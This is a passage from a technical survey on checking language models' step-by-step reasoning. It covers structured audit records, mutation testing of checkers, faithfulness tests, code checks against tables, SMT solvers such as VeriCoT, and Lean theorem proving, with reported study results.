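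| Incomplete trace | The trace skips an operation that frees the memory | Parsing |
| Fabricated path | The trace follows a branch that does not exist | Parsing |
| Reliance on dead code | The evidence comes from a block that can never run | Parsing |
| Inconsistent verdict | The record identifies a bug but concludes that the code is safe | Parsing and language model |

Two of the parsing checks catch the error about the cache. The parser finds operations in steps 3 and 4 that are missing from the first block, and it finds nothing in the code to support the claim that `cache_remove` frees `e`. VERA therefore rejects the record even though the verdict is right.

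The parser reads an excerpt of the source code without compiling it, so it cannot follow operations inside functions outside the excerpt, and it issues a warning in such cases. Some checks also catch only part of the failure they are named after. The path check that Hu and colleagues describe tests whether each path in the trace appears in the record's own list of paths, so a model that listed an invented branch and then referred to it consistently would pass.

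### Planting errors to grade the checker

Measuring how many errors a checker misses usually requires people to label errors in many chains. Hu and colleagues avoided this with mutation testing, a software engineering technique that adds faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. The fixed fields of a record make this easy to automate. A script can delete a step from the trace, reverse the order of two state changes, erase the link between two pointers or flip the verdict, so each inserted error is known exactly.

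Hu and colleagues designed 13 such alterations and applied them to records by Claude Sonnet 5 in which VERA had found no errors or only minor ones, producing 2,768 altered records. VERA found all the planted errors in state transitions, paths and verdicts. It found 53–68% of scope errors, depending on the type of bug, 59–71% of incomplete traces, and 44–91% of cases of reliance on dead code. The paper's text gives 91.5% for incomplete traces, which does not match its results table. Results varied much more for the two checks that use a language model. VERA found 20–47% of the planted assumptions with GPT-4.1 and 90–100% with Mistral Large.

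For comparison, Hu and colleagues gave the same altered records to LLM judges and asked them to look for the same eight types of failure. GPT-4.1 found only 10–44% of the errors in trace completeness, which are hard to notice because the judge has to spot something missing. Mistral Large found nearly all the planted errors in most categories, but on some checks it raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases.

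Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the LLM judge on every check that VERA does mainly by parsing. Their table does not support this when Mistral Large is the judge, since it found 94–100% of scope errors and incomplete traces with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. The judge's real false-alarm rate may be higher, however, because the reported rate covers only records with an error planted elsewhere. The scoring also disregarded errors already present before the alteration, so a judge that flagged most of the original records could still score well.

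Planted errors can also be the kind the checker is designed to find. If a program inserts a reference to an undeclared path, a check for undeclared paths will find it almost by definition. Hu and colleagues respond that their alterations represent mistakes models really make. They had three language models list any flaws they saw in 3,000 unaltered records, without telling them the eight types. All but 21 of the 41,365 reported flaws fitted one of the types. This supports the choice of categories, but it does not show that VERA finds natural errors as often as planted ones. The reports also came from language models, and nobody established how many of the flaws were real.

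### What free-form judges missed

Two security experts checked some of the prose explanations by reviewing the answers of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a use-after-free bug and its patched version. The models gave the right verdict 46–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and rarely identified the correct type of bug.

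The paper's abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results do not include this figure. They report that 19–34% of responses, depending on the model, contained unverifiable claims about code or conventions outside the excerpt. They also show that 55–61% of claims based on outside knowledge, such as references to known vulnerabilities, were wrong. Only Claude Sonnet 5 made such claims often, in 44% of its responses. None of these figures separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones, so they cannot confirm the 60%.

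Hu and colleagues also report that LLM judges, which read free prose and graded each explanation as a whole, missed 87% of the reasoning flaws that VERA detected. The abstract instead describes VERA as exposing 87% of the errors that free-form judges miss, which would be a different ratio.

The 87% is how often the judge failed to report an error when VERA's own parsing checks flagged one. Those flags were treated as correct without human labels to confirm them. VERA and the judge also read different texts, since the model wrote a record for VERA and a prose explanation for the judge. Leaving a pointer out of the record is a scope error, but a prose explanation that leaves out the same pointer may be sound. The 87% also seems to count each type of error separately. If whole explanations are counted instead, the published results imply that the judges missed at most 59–78%, depending on the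 judge model.

VERA flagged at least 91% of the records in this comparison. Either almost all the analyses were flawed or some of the flags were false alarms, and people would have to read a sample of flagged records to find out. Some flags are clearly correct. In one record, the model set a pointer to null, used it in the next step and still reported no null-pointer bug. The free-form judge found nothing wrong with the analysis of that function.

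Judges given more specific instructions came closer to VERA's results, even without a record. When Hu and colleagues asked judges to look for the eight types of failure in the prose, the judges and VERA both found an error in 78–91% of cases. But two checkers that flag nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they detect different faults.

VERA's flags were also almost equally common for correct and incorrect verdicts, with a difference of at most five percentage points for each parsing-based check. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons. A user can also infer very little from a flag about whether the verdict is correct. The structured audits of medical rules were more useful here, since records that failed them were much more likely to have a wrong answer.

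### Whether the record is the model's working

A model might decide on an answer first and then write checkable reasoning to match it. That reasoning would not be causally faithful, even if every step were valid.

Cohen and Cohen showed that a model need not work the way its record suggests. They changed the format so that `consistent_sports` received only one of the two sports it was supposed to compare. One sport is not enough to make the comparison, but accuracy stayed about the same (97.4% before the change and 98.4% after). The model could still see the other sport earlier in its own text. When they ran the step separately on its stated input alone, its output matched the original 57% of the time.

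Most steps in the normal format did better. Cohen and Cohen took 25 steps from 12 language tasks, replaced each step's output with the result of running that step separately, and let the model continue. The replacement significantly changed the model's continuation for only three steps. This suggests that the model usually relied on the inputs it listed, although finding no difference does not prove that there is none.

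*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between the record and the answer more directly, using tasks in which the record determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false, and the marks determine the score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. The twelve open models tested often gave an answer that matched their own record but then failed to give one that matched the edited record. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases counted as consistent fell by an average of 18–23 percentage points when the model had to match the edited record as well as its own.

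The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on a task of tracing a short Python function. Its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases but followed the edited trace in only 16%. It could work out the answer directly from the code, so it did not need the trace. Ignoring a planted mistake shows that the answer did not depend on that part of the record, though it is not a fault in itself. Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so their results do not cover models that reason at length in a separate chain before filling in the form.

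Requiring a model to record its reasoning can change how it works. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether pairs of software patches would produce the same test results. A template required it to state its premises and trace each test before concluding. In one case, the model without the template assumed that `format` was Python's standard function. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the project had its own `format`, which would make one of the patches crash. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model also took about 2.8 times as many steps, which may explain some of the gain. Ugare and Chandra graded only the final answers and acknowledge that some correct ones may rest on flawed reasoning.

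An auditor can make the answer depend on the record by having a program calculate the answer from it. When Somov and colleagues did this, the gap between original and edited records mostly disappeared. VERA could do the same for use-after-free bugs, with a program that returns "vulnerable" whenever the trace shows an access to freed memory. The record would then determine the verdict, but it would not show why the model had listed `cache_remove` as freeing the entry. The model could have believed the comment, or it could have first decided that the code looked vulnerable and then listed the operation to support that verdict.

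## Checking steps by running generated code against the data

A program that calculates the answer from a model's record will get it wrong if the record misstates the data. A code check can catch such errors because it runs on the original data. It can check free prose as well as fixed records, as long as a program can read the data, for example from a spreadsheet or a database.

### The procedure

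1. Pick out the claims that the chain makes about the data. They include values it quotes, values it calculates and statements about a whole set of rows, such as "only two regions sold more than 100 units".
2. Have a language model write a query or program for each claim.
3. Run each program on the original data.
4. Compare the result with the claim, allowing for rounding.
5. Record "pass", "fail" or "could not run".

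In step 2, the auditor should ask the model to find the quantity rather than to confirm the chain's value. If the chain says that North sold 260 units, the instruction should be to find North's total sales, without mentioning 260. The model then has no number to copy into its program, and step 4 becomes a comparison that needs no language model.

The third verdict, "not verifiable", matters because some claims go beyond the data. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) gives two versions of a prompt for checking claims against tables. One allows only "supported" and "refuted", so the model has to guess when the table lacks the necessary information. The other adds "not verifiable". In both, the model can write SQL or Python, see the result and continue until it reaches a verdict. Both also let the model answer without running any code, which an auditor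 who wants a repeatable result should rule out.

A crash in the auditor's program is not evidence against the claim, but a crash in a program that is part of the chain itself can count against that step. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, labelled such steps as faulty when they built training data for a checker of scientific reasoning. They note that scientific tools, such as those for comparing protein sequences, often take one to five minutes per run, so their checker scores the use of a tool without running it. This saves time, but the score is a model's judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

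### Two chains about the same table

Suppose a company's sales table has two quarters and three regions, and someone asks which region sold the most.

| Region | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 |
| South | 140 | 110 |
| East | 90 | 200 |

The totals are 270, 250 and 290, so the answer is East.

In chain A, the model writes that North sold 120 + 150 = 260, South 250 and East 290, and concludes that East sold the most. A program that adds up North's row returns 270, so the first claim is wrong. The error does not change the answer, because 260 and 270 are both less than 290.

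In chain B, the model writes that the highest quarterly figure is 200, that this figure belongs to East, and that East therefore sold the most. A program will confirm all three claims. The rule behind the argument, that the region with the best single quarter has the highest total, would also pass a test against the data, because it happens to be true of this table. But the rule is not true in general, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two claims.

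A single run on the original data tests only the chain's values, so the auditor changes the data to expose the flaw in chain B's method. Suppose North's second quarter is 190 instead of 150. North's total is now 310, which makes North the right answer, but East still has the best single quarter. To run this test, the auditor has a model write chain B's method as a program that takes any table, then compares its output with that of a trusted program that adds up each row.

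The alteration has to be one on which the two methods disagree:

| North's second quarter | North's total | Highest total | Highest single quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 270 | East | East |
| 160 | 280 | East | East |
| 190 | 310 | North | East |
| 210 | 330 | North | North |

If the auditor changes only this cell, the shortcut gives a clearly wrong answer only for values between 170 and 200. An auditor should therefore try many alterations, or choose them with likely shortcuts in mind. Testing on altered data also cannot replace the first test, because Chain A's method of adding up each region is correct, and a program that carries it out will add correctly, without the slip about North.

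### Earlier work on varying the inputs

In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test models on mathematical word problems. They had GPT-4o replace the numbers in each problem with named parameters and write a Python function that solves it. They kept the function only if it gave the right answer for the original numbers. GPT-4o then proposed five new sets of numbers and rewrote the problem for each, and the function computed the new answers.

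With written reasoning, GPT-4o itself solved 93.7% of the original problems from GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, but only 75.7% of the variants. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 50.8%. It solved every variant for only 59% of the GSM8K problems whose original version it had solved.

These results measure how reliably a model solves a type of problem, not whether a particular chain was sound. The model solved each variant afresh, so it might have used a good method the first time and made a mistake the second time. Three experts also checked the answer keys for 100 cases from each set and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, some because the new numbers made no sense and others because the function was wrong. All of these functions had given the right answer for the original numbers. The errors probably explain some, but not all,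 of the fall in accuracy.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar test, which swaps values between tables to see whether a model bases its conclusions on the table it is given. The altered tables must be internally consistent. If the sales table had a column for totals, an auditor who changed North's second-quarter figure would also have to update North's total.

Rerunning the model on altered facts can also fail because the model may fall back on real-world knowledge. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports that models could often read a single altered cell correctly but were less accurate on questions that needed more steps. In many of the changed answers, the model had begun to justify its answer with such knowledge instead of the values in the table. Running the chain's method as a program avoids this problem because the program uses only the data in the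 table.

### Training a checker to use tools

An auditor can prompt a general-purpose model to write the checking code, or use a process reward model that has learned to run code while scoring each step. *TATTOO* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaTToo, a process reward model of this kind for tables.

They first looked at why existing process reward models struggle with tables. They used such a model to select the best chain from sets of 32 candidates, and experts classified the errors in 500 selections that had a wrong answer. In 47.7% of these, the chain had picked out the wrong part of the table, and in 34.3% it had misused what it picked out. One question was about the average prominence of Congolese mountains at least 3,000 metres high. The chain picked out the columns for country and elevation but not the one for prominence, and the reward model still marked this step as correct.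 In another test, they replaced the part of the table quoted in a chain with a random part. The scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model without tools, hardly changed.

To train TaTToo, Zou and colleagues collected reasoning chains from strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and used human annotators and language models to remove poor ones. They labelled each step +1 or −1 and added an explanation of the label. They then replaced any manual lookup or calculation in the explanations with a tool call and its output. The tools were short Python or SQL programs for calculations, and functions that fetch particular rows, columns or cells. This produced more than 60,000 training examples.

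An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate these examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Its reward for each step was:

*s* = [1 if its label is right] + λ₁ log *p* + λ₂ [1 if its explanation uses the tool output correctly]

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the right label, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the second and third terms. The second term penalizes a low *p*.

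When TaTToo checks a chain, it finds the part of the table needed to answer the question and keeps it available for later steps that rely on it. For each step, it writes an explanation with tool calls and gives a score. The chain's score is the average of its step scores.

Zou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write 32 chains for each question and used different checkers to choose one. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

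| How the answer was chosen | Numerical questions | Fact checking | Data analysis | Wikipedia tables | Several tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.5 | 77.4 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 20.1 |
| LLM judge | 66.9 | 78.6 | 28.4 | 68.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, no tools | 75.3 | 79.8 | 32.4 | 72.6 | 28.6 |
| TaTToo, 8 billion parameters | 78.1 | 82.0 | 34.3 | 74.9 | 30.5 |

TaTToo beat the LLM judge by 3 to 11 percentage points and beat a process reward model nine times its size by about 2 to 3 points. Much of this advantage seems to depend on rewarding the use of tool outputs. Without that part of the reward, TaTToo scored 74.6, 76.3 and 30.3 on the first three tasks, below the larger model without tools.

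A checker can help choose more right answers without finding more flawed steps. Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, tested step checking directly on 1,916 steps that they had labelled by hand. They used GenPRM, a process reward model that first assesses a step in words and then writes and runs Python code. Across four sets of table questions, its 32-billion-parameter version judged 83–95% of steps correctly with the code and 80–88% without it. An LLM judge of the same size judged 82–90% correctly. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 71% of all the steps were correct and a checker that passed every step would have scored 71% overall.

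Tang and colleagues also looked at 60 steps on which GenPRM changed its verdict after running code. The new verdict was better in 43 cases and worse in 17. Code helped with counting, adding and fetching particular cells.

They also found that a chain's average step score poorly predicted whether its answer was right. The average rises with true but irrelevant steps and falls with harmless errors. An auditor should therefore examine each failed claim and check whether the answer depends on it.

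### How often models misread tables

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured what they call data-referencing errors, in which the chain gives a wrong value, perhaps from a neighbouring column, or leaves out rows that it should have included. One question asked for the number of first places in a table of 20 cycling results. Qwen3-8B listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places. It rechecked its work several times, but left out the same row each time and answered 16. A one-line program that counts the rows with a 1 in the "Placing" column returns 17.

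The study covered nine open models, most of them small. The last column below follows from the rates that Yang and colleagues published.

| Model and data | Responses with a misreading | Right answers with a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, Wikipedia tables | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia tables | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial reports | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Wikipedia tables | 46.5% | 25.6% |

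Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or misquote anything reduced its rate on Wikipedia tables only slightly, from 14.0% to 12.5%.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found these misreadings by comparing each response with the table. It was also given the correct answer, which helped it notice errors. Three annotators checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with about 93% of them on average. That is accurate enough to show that misreadings are common, but not to measure a rate as low as 5.7% precisely.

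Many of the misreadings were avoidable. In one test, a small model without access to the correct answers flagged passages with suspected misreadings, and the original model rewrote them. This raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of table questions from 54.8% to 61.7%.

### Recomputing every step

A program can check every step when the whole procedure is known in advance. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 operations, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". A program then extracted the value each model wrote for each step and recalculated it from that model's own earlier values. Under this check, step 3 of the courier chain would pass, since 36 + 16 is 52, and only step 2 would fail. The check therefore finds where an error began without counting its consequences as further errors.

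Ten of the models showed intermediate values in at least half of their outputs. On average, they completed 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before the first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step one. Most first errors were in arithmetic. As procedures got longer, a larger share came from losing track, for example by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier value.

For seven of these models, 12–20% of all outputs had a right answer but at least one incorrect step. These models answered only 31–49% of the problems correctly, so such outputs made up 29–41% of their right answers. Much larger models did better. Only about 2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's right answers had an incorrect step, although this figure covers a smaller set of tasks.

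A step counted as incorrect if it was skipped or if its value differed from the recalculated one by more than 0.1%. Raising the tolerance to 1% increased the average share of steps that the model Magistral Small completed before its first error from 51.7% to 85.1%, so many of its "errors" were small approximations. An auditor should set the tolerance according to how precise the answer needs to be and report it with the results.

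### When the code repeats the chain's misreading

A code check can pass a false claim if the program contains the same mistake as the chain. Yang and colleagues give an example of a judge making this kind of error. In a medal table, the Soviet Union's row has "\*7\*" in the gold column and 3 in the silver column. A model wrote that the Soviet Union had won 7 silver medals, more than any other country. Without the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 concluded that all the values matched the table. When given the correct answer, Sweden, it correctly placed the 7 in the gold column.

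A model that writes checking code after reading such a chain could make the same mistake, for instance by typing in a list of silver medal counts that starts with 7. The program would run, find that 7 is the highest number and pass the claim. One warning sign is code that uses a number from the chain where it should use a column name. To prevent this, the auditor can withhold the chain from the model that writes the code and require every value to come from the data file. This will not help if the table is unclear and both models misread it the same way.

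### When the code answers a different question

A program can also run without errors and return a true result that doesn't test the claim. To check that East sold the most, a model might write a program that finds the highest number in the table and returns its region. The program returns "East", so the claim passes, but the program repeats chain B's mistake. The same problem arises when a model mistranslates a sentence into logic.

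Sometimes such an error causes a false alarm instead. Tang and colleagues found that the model was inconsistent about counting the header as a row, so its program read the wrong row. In the sales table, a program could fetch North's figures instead of South's. Other programs printed most or all of the table instead of selecting the relevant rows, which left the model to find the values by reading.

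In the extreme case, a program returns an answer without any steps to calculate it, so running it successfully doesn't show whether the answer is right. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, studied models that answer by writing code. On a set of school-level problems, 16% of the programs written by one model, StarCoder2, were of this kind.

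Altered data can expose these faults in the checking code too. If the auditor changes North's figures and the program still returns the same total for North, it is not reading them. If the program returns "East" when North's second quarter is 190, it is not adding up the regions.

### When the table is wrong

A code check compares a claim with the data but does not check whether the data are right. If someone typed East's second quarter as 2,000 instead of 200, a chain that gives East's total as 2,090 will pass. A fault is easier to notice when the table stores East's figures as text, because a Python program may join them instead of adding them and return "90200", which would make a correct claim fail. A missing value may crash the program, or the program may silently treat it as zero.

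After finding an error in a table, an auditor still has to decide how to handle it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 154 questions about tables with known errors. When the models could run code, they were 39 to 59 percentage points more accurate with a repaired table than with one where the errors were only marked. Marking the errors had little clear effect compared with leaving the table unchanged.

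To repair the tables, reviewers corrected a wrong value if the rest of the table showed what it should be, and otherwise removed the row. This choice can change the answer. For example, East sold the most if the auditor corrects its 2,000 to 200, but North did if the auditor removes East's row. The auditor should record each repair along with the verdicts that depend on it.

Asking a model to look over the table first doesn't reliably find the faulty rows. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. A program that checks for missing values, text in number columns and figures outside a plausible range gives the same result whatever the order of the rows.

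### When there is nothing to compute

Some steps contain no claim that a program can test. In chain B, the whole argument depends on the inference marked by "therefore", but the table has no value to compare it with. If the auditor's software looks only for numbers, it will skip such a step, and the report may then show no errors.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a checker that works this way. It searches a solution for expressions of the form "9 × 5 = 50", recalculates them and looks for inconsistent or impossible quantities. Zhang used it to select training examples from a model's own solutions to GSM8K problems, and it rejected about 34% of the solutions with a correct answer. A manual audit suggested that few of these rejections were mistaken. But about 22% of the solutions with a correct answer contained no expression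 the checker could recognize, and these passed the arithmetic check automatically. A solution could also pass that check with up to 20% of its expressions wrong.

The same gap appears when a model does not show its intermediate values. In the study by Panda and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave more right answers than most of the other models but showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs, so the step-by-step check could not assess the rest. An auditor should list such outputs, and steps like the "therefore" in chain B, as "nothing to run", separately from passes and crashes.

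The number of steps in this category depends on the task. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, the steps of a chain without the original problem and asked it to carry them out with tools such as a calculator. When the original answer was right, the second model reached it for 98% of GSM8K problems and 95% of MATH problems, but for only 38.5% of HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A step such as "find out where the film's director was born" doesn't include the data needed to carry it out, so an auditor needs a source document before code can check the result.

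## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

A program cannot execute the "therefore" in chain B, but a logic solver can test it. The chain's premises are that the highest quarterly figure is 200 and that it belongs to East, and its conclusion is that East sold the most overall. An auditor can give a solver both premises and the negation of the conclusion, and check whether all three can be true at once. They can if, for example, North sold 120 and 190 and East sold 90 and 200. The conclusion therefore does not follow from these premises, whatever the real table contains.

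A solver works only on formulas, so the chain's sentences must first be translated and any unstated premises added. A language model usually does both, and it can make mistakes in either. *Sequent-Prover*, a 2026 paper on training models to write solver code, warns that if the model omits a premise or adds inconsistent assumptions, the solver may return a valid result about the wrong problem.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain

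VeriCoT, the method that Feng and colleagues developed, keeps a set of established statements, which is empty at the start. It takes the steps of the chain in order and treats each one as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. If it fails, the verdict is *untranslatable*.
2. The solver Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the verdict is *contradiction*.
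3. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes and joins the set.
4. If neither is the case, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. Z3 discards any premise that conflicts with the established statements.
5. An LLM judge can then assess whether the premises are acceptable. This part is optional.
6. Z3 repeats the entailment test with the new premises. If the step now follows, it passes and joins the set along with its premises. If not, the verdict is *ungrounded*.

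The chain is valid if every step passes.

In the first of these stages, the model must try to use names introduced in earlier steps, because a solver treats `age` and `years_old` as unrelated. If the existing names are not enough, the model is prompted to declare new ones and the translation starts again, up to three times.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

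| Step in the chain | Formula | Supporting premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same statement, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | The same rule with "age < 21", from the document |
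| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None needed |

When VeriCoT reaches the second step, the statements established so far give Charlie's birth year and home but not his age, so they neither entail nor contradict the step's formula. The model then proposes the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, which limits Charlie's age to 2023 − 2005 = 18. No age can be both at most 18 and more than 18, so the step follows.

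The third step is narrower than the rule in the document and follows from it, because everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. If the document had set the limit at 18 and the chain had set it at 21, a 20-year-old would be a counterexample. The last step follows from the first three.

### The same chain with a false step

Suppose the second step claims that Charlie is at most 15. The final answer stays the same, because anyone aged 15 or younger is also under 21. As the first section explained, the premise about age sets only an upper limit. It neither entails nor contradicts this step, so the correct verdict is "ungrounded". A contradiction would also require a lower limit. Someone who has not yet had a birthday this year is one year younger than the subtraction gives, so a suitable premise is age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1 for any year y after the birth. With this premise, Charlie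 must be at least 17, which contradicts the step.

The verdict also depends on when this premise is added, because VeriCoT tests for contradiction before it generates premises and afterwards tests only for entailment. If an earlier step had introduced the lower limit, the verdict would be "contradiction". If the model proposes the lower limit while looking for support for this step, the verdict is "ungrounded", even though the premise shows that the step is false. An auditor who wants to separate false steps from unsupported ones should repeat the contradiction test after adding premises.

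The published algorithm also appears to add ungrounded steps to the set of established statements. A later step claiming that Charlie is under 16 would then pass, because it follows from the ungrounded one. If the set also contained the lower age limit, it would contradict itself. The chain as a whole still fails, but an auditor who reports verdicts step by step should keep ungrounded steps out of the set, or mark every later step that passes by relying on one.

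### Where the missing premises come from

Most of the chains that VeriCoT passes depend on premises that a language model wrote. On a set of logic puzzles, the method passed 45.2% of chains with premise generation and 3.3% without it.

Z3 checks these premises only for consistency. The premise "Charlie is 14 in 2023" is consistent with the first step and entails that he is at most 15. If a model proposed this premise, the false step would pass unless the judge rejected it.

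A premise can also repeat the step it is meant to support. In a tax law example from Feng and colleagues, one step in the chain is that section 3306(c)(1) of a statute covers all agricultural labour. The model supplied the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labelled it as common sense. The step follows only because the premise is the same legal claim.

The LLM judge is meant to catch such cases. It checks whether the source document supports the premises drawn from it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable in context. Across three datasets, the judge accepted 87–96% of the document premises and 84–93% of the common-sense ones. Feng and colleagues do not compare these verdicts with human ones, so the figures do not show how many premises were acceptable. Still, the list of premises is useful to a human auditor, who can read a few short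 statements instead of working out which assumptions the chain relies on.

*Safin-1.5*, a 2026 system that answers questions with a solver, gives the language model a smaller role. The solver searches for a proof of a claim and a proof of its negation, and identifies the missing links that block each proof. The model judges only whether the links proposed to fill these gaps are reasonable. Searching in both directions has an advantage over VeriCoT's approach, which looks only for premises that support the step. In Charlie's case, trying to prove that he is older than 15 could bring up the lower age limit.

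An auditor must also decide which premises a step may use. If the established statements include the whole sales table from the previous section, they entail that East sold the most, because its total of 290 is the highest. VeriCoT would then pass chain B's conclusion even though the chain gives a bad reason for it. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a theorem prover may use only the statements that a step cites as support. Chain B would fail this test, but so would a sound step that relies on an obvious fact without citing it.

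### What VeriCoT's results measure

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 400 logic puzzles from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. They compared it with Explanation-Refiner, which uses a theorem prover to correct an explanation over several rounds, and with what they call the direct SMT baseline, which has a model classify and translate the steps together. The baseline tests inferences for entailment, but tests steps based on documents or common sense only for consistency.

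The table gives the percentage of chains that passed and, in brackets, the percentage of those chains with a right answer.

| Method | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8 (83.3) | 1.5 (80.0) | 6.8 (92.0) |
| Direct SMT baseline | 10.0 (96.1) | 5.9 (72.2) | 4.8 (94.1) |
| VeriCoT without premise generation | 3.3 (100) | 2.9 (57.1) | 0.6 (50.0) |
| VeriCoT | 45.2 (94.1) | 25.3 (84.3) | 15.2 (87.0) |
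| VeriCoT's chains before checking | – (75.8) | – (81.4) | – (80.0) |

VeriCoT passed by far the most chains on each dataset. The figure in brackets, which Feng and colleagues call "precision", is the share of passed chains that had a right answer, not the share of passed steps that were sound. If VeriCoT had passed the courier chain, it would have counted as a success despite its false claim that two 7 kg boxes weigh 16 kg. The study has no human labels for individual steps, so it cannot show how many flaws VeriCoT missed.

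A pass was a useful sign of a right answer on ProofWriter, where chains that passed had an accuracy of 94.1% instead of 75.8%. The difference was small on BioASQ, where about 86 chains passed and had only two or three more right answers than 86 randomly picked chains would have had. A rejection did not prove that the answer was wrong, since most of the rejected chains on all three datasets had the right one.

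"Ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure. In one ProofWriter puzzle, one step correctly lists the mouse eating the tiger but wrongly adds that no other eating relationships exist, although the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT rejected that step and passed the three that followed.

Those three passes mean little because of how the model translated the steps. One step was that the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big if anything visits it, so the mouse is big. The model translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse and the rule holds, then the mouse is big". That formula is true in every possible situation, so passing the check doesn't establish that the mouse is big.

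Feng and colleagues also gave the model the verdicts and asked it to revise the chains that had failed. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.7 percentage points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA.

One of the revised chains shows why a chain that passes the check still needs careful reading. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The first version stated that these channels admit molecules with a mass of up to 1,000 daltons, and later that they admit therapeutic macromolecules. VeriCoT reported a contradiction because, according to a common-sense premise, such macromolecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons.

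The revised version is based on Cx43, a particular connexin, and Feng and colleagues report that it passed. But its formulas still contain the same conflict. Under these formulas, Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels and admit macromolecules, hemichannels admit nothing above 1,000 daltons, and macromolecules are heavier than that. The solver finds no contradiction because the formulas can all be true if no macromolecules exist. An auditor could expose the conflict by adding the statement that at least one macromolecule exists and rerunning the solver.

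### Turning mathematical steps into Lean theorems

Mathematical steps often need a proof assistant, because a solver may be unable to prove general statements, such as the rule that an integer is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), for each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean 4 theorem whose proof would support that step. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then tries to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the proof.

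In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the reasoning step concludes that the original price was $36. GPT-4o translates the step into a theorem, which assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price. The goal is to prove that the original price is 36. The factor 0.4 comes from GPT-4o's reading of the discount. If GPT-4o had written 0.6 by mistake, the theorem would be false and a correct step would go unproved.

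A short program could check the shirt's price just as well as Lean. Lean is more useful for a claim such as |x + 4|·|x − 1| + |x + 4|·|x + 5| = 0 if and only if x = −4. A program can test many values of x, but the Lean proof covers every real number.

Each step ends up in one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No check needed | GPT-4o considered the step too simple to need a theorem. The prompt does not allow this for numerical operations. |
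| Translation failed | GPT-4o produced no statement that Lean accepts as well formed in up to three attempts. |
| Proved | Lean accepted a proof. |
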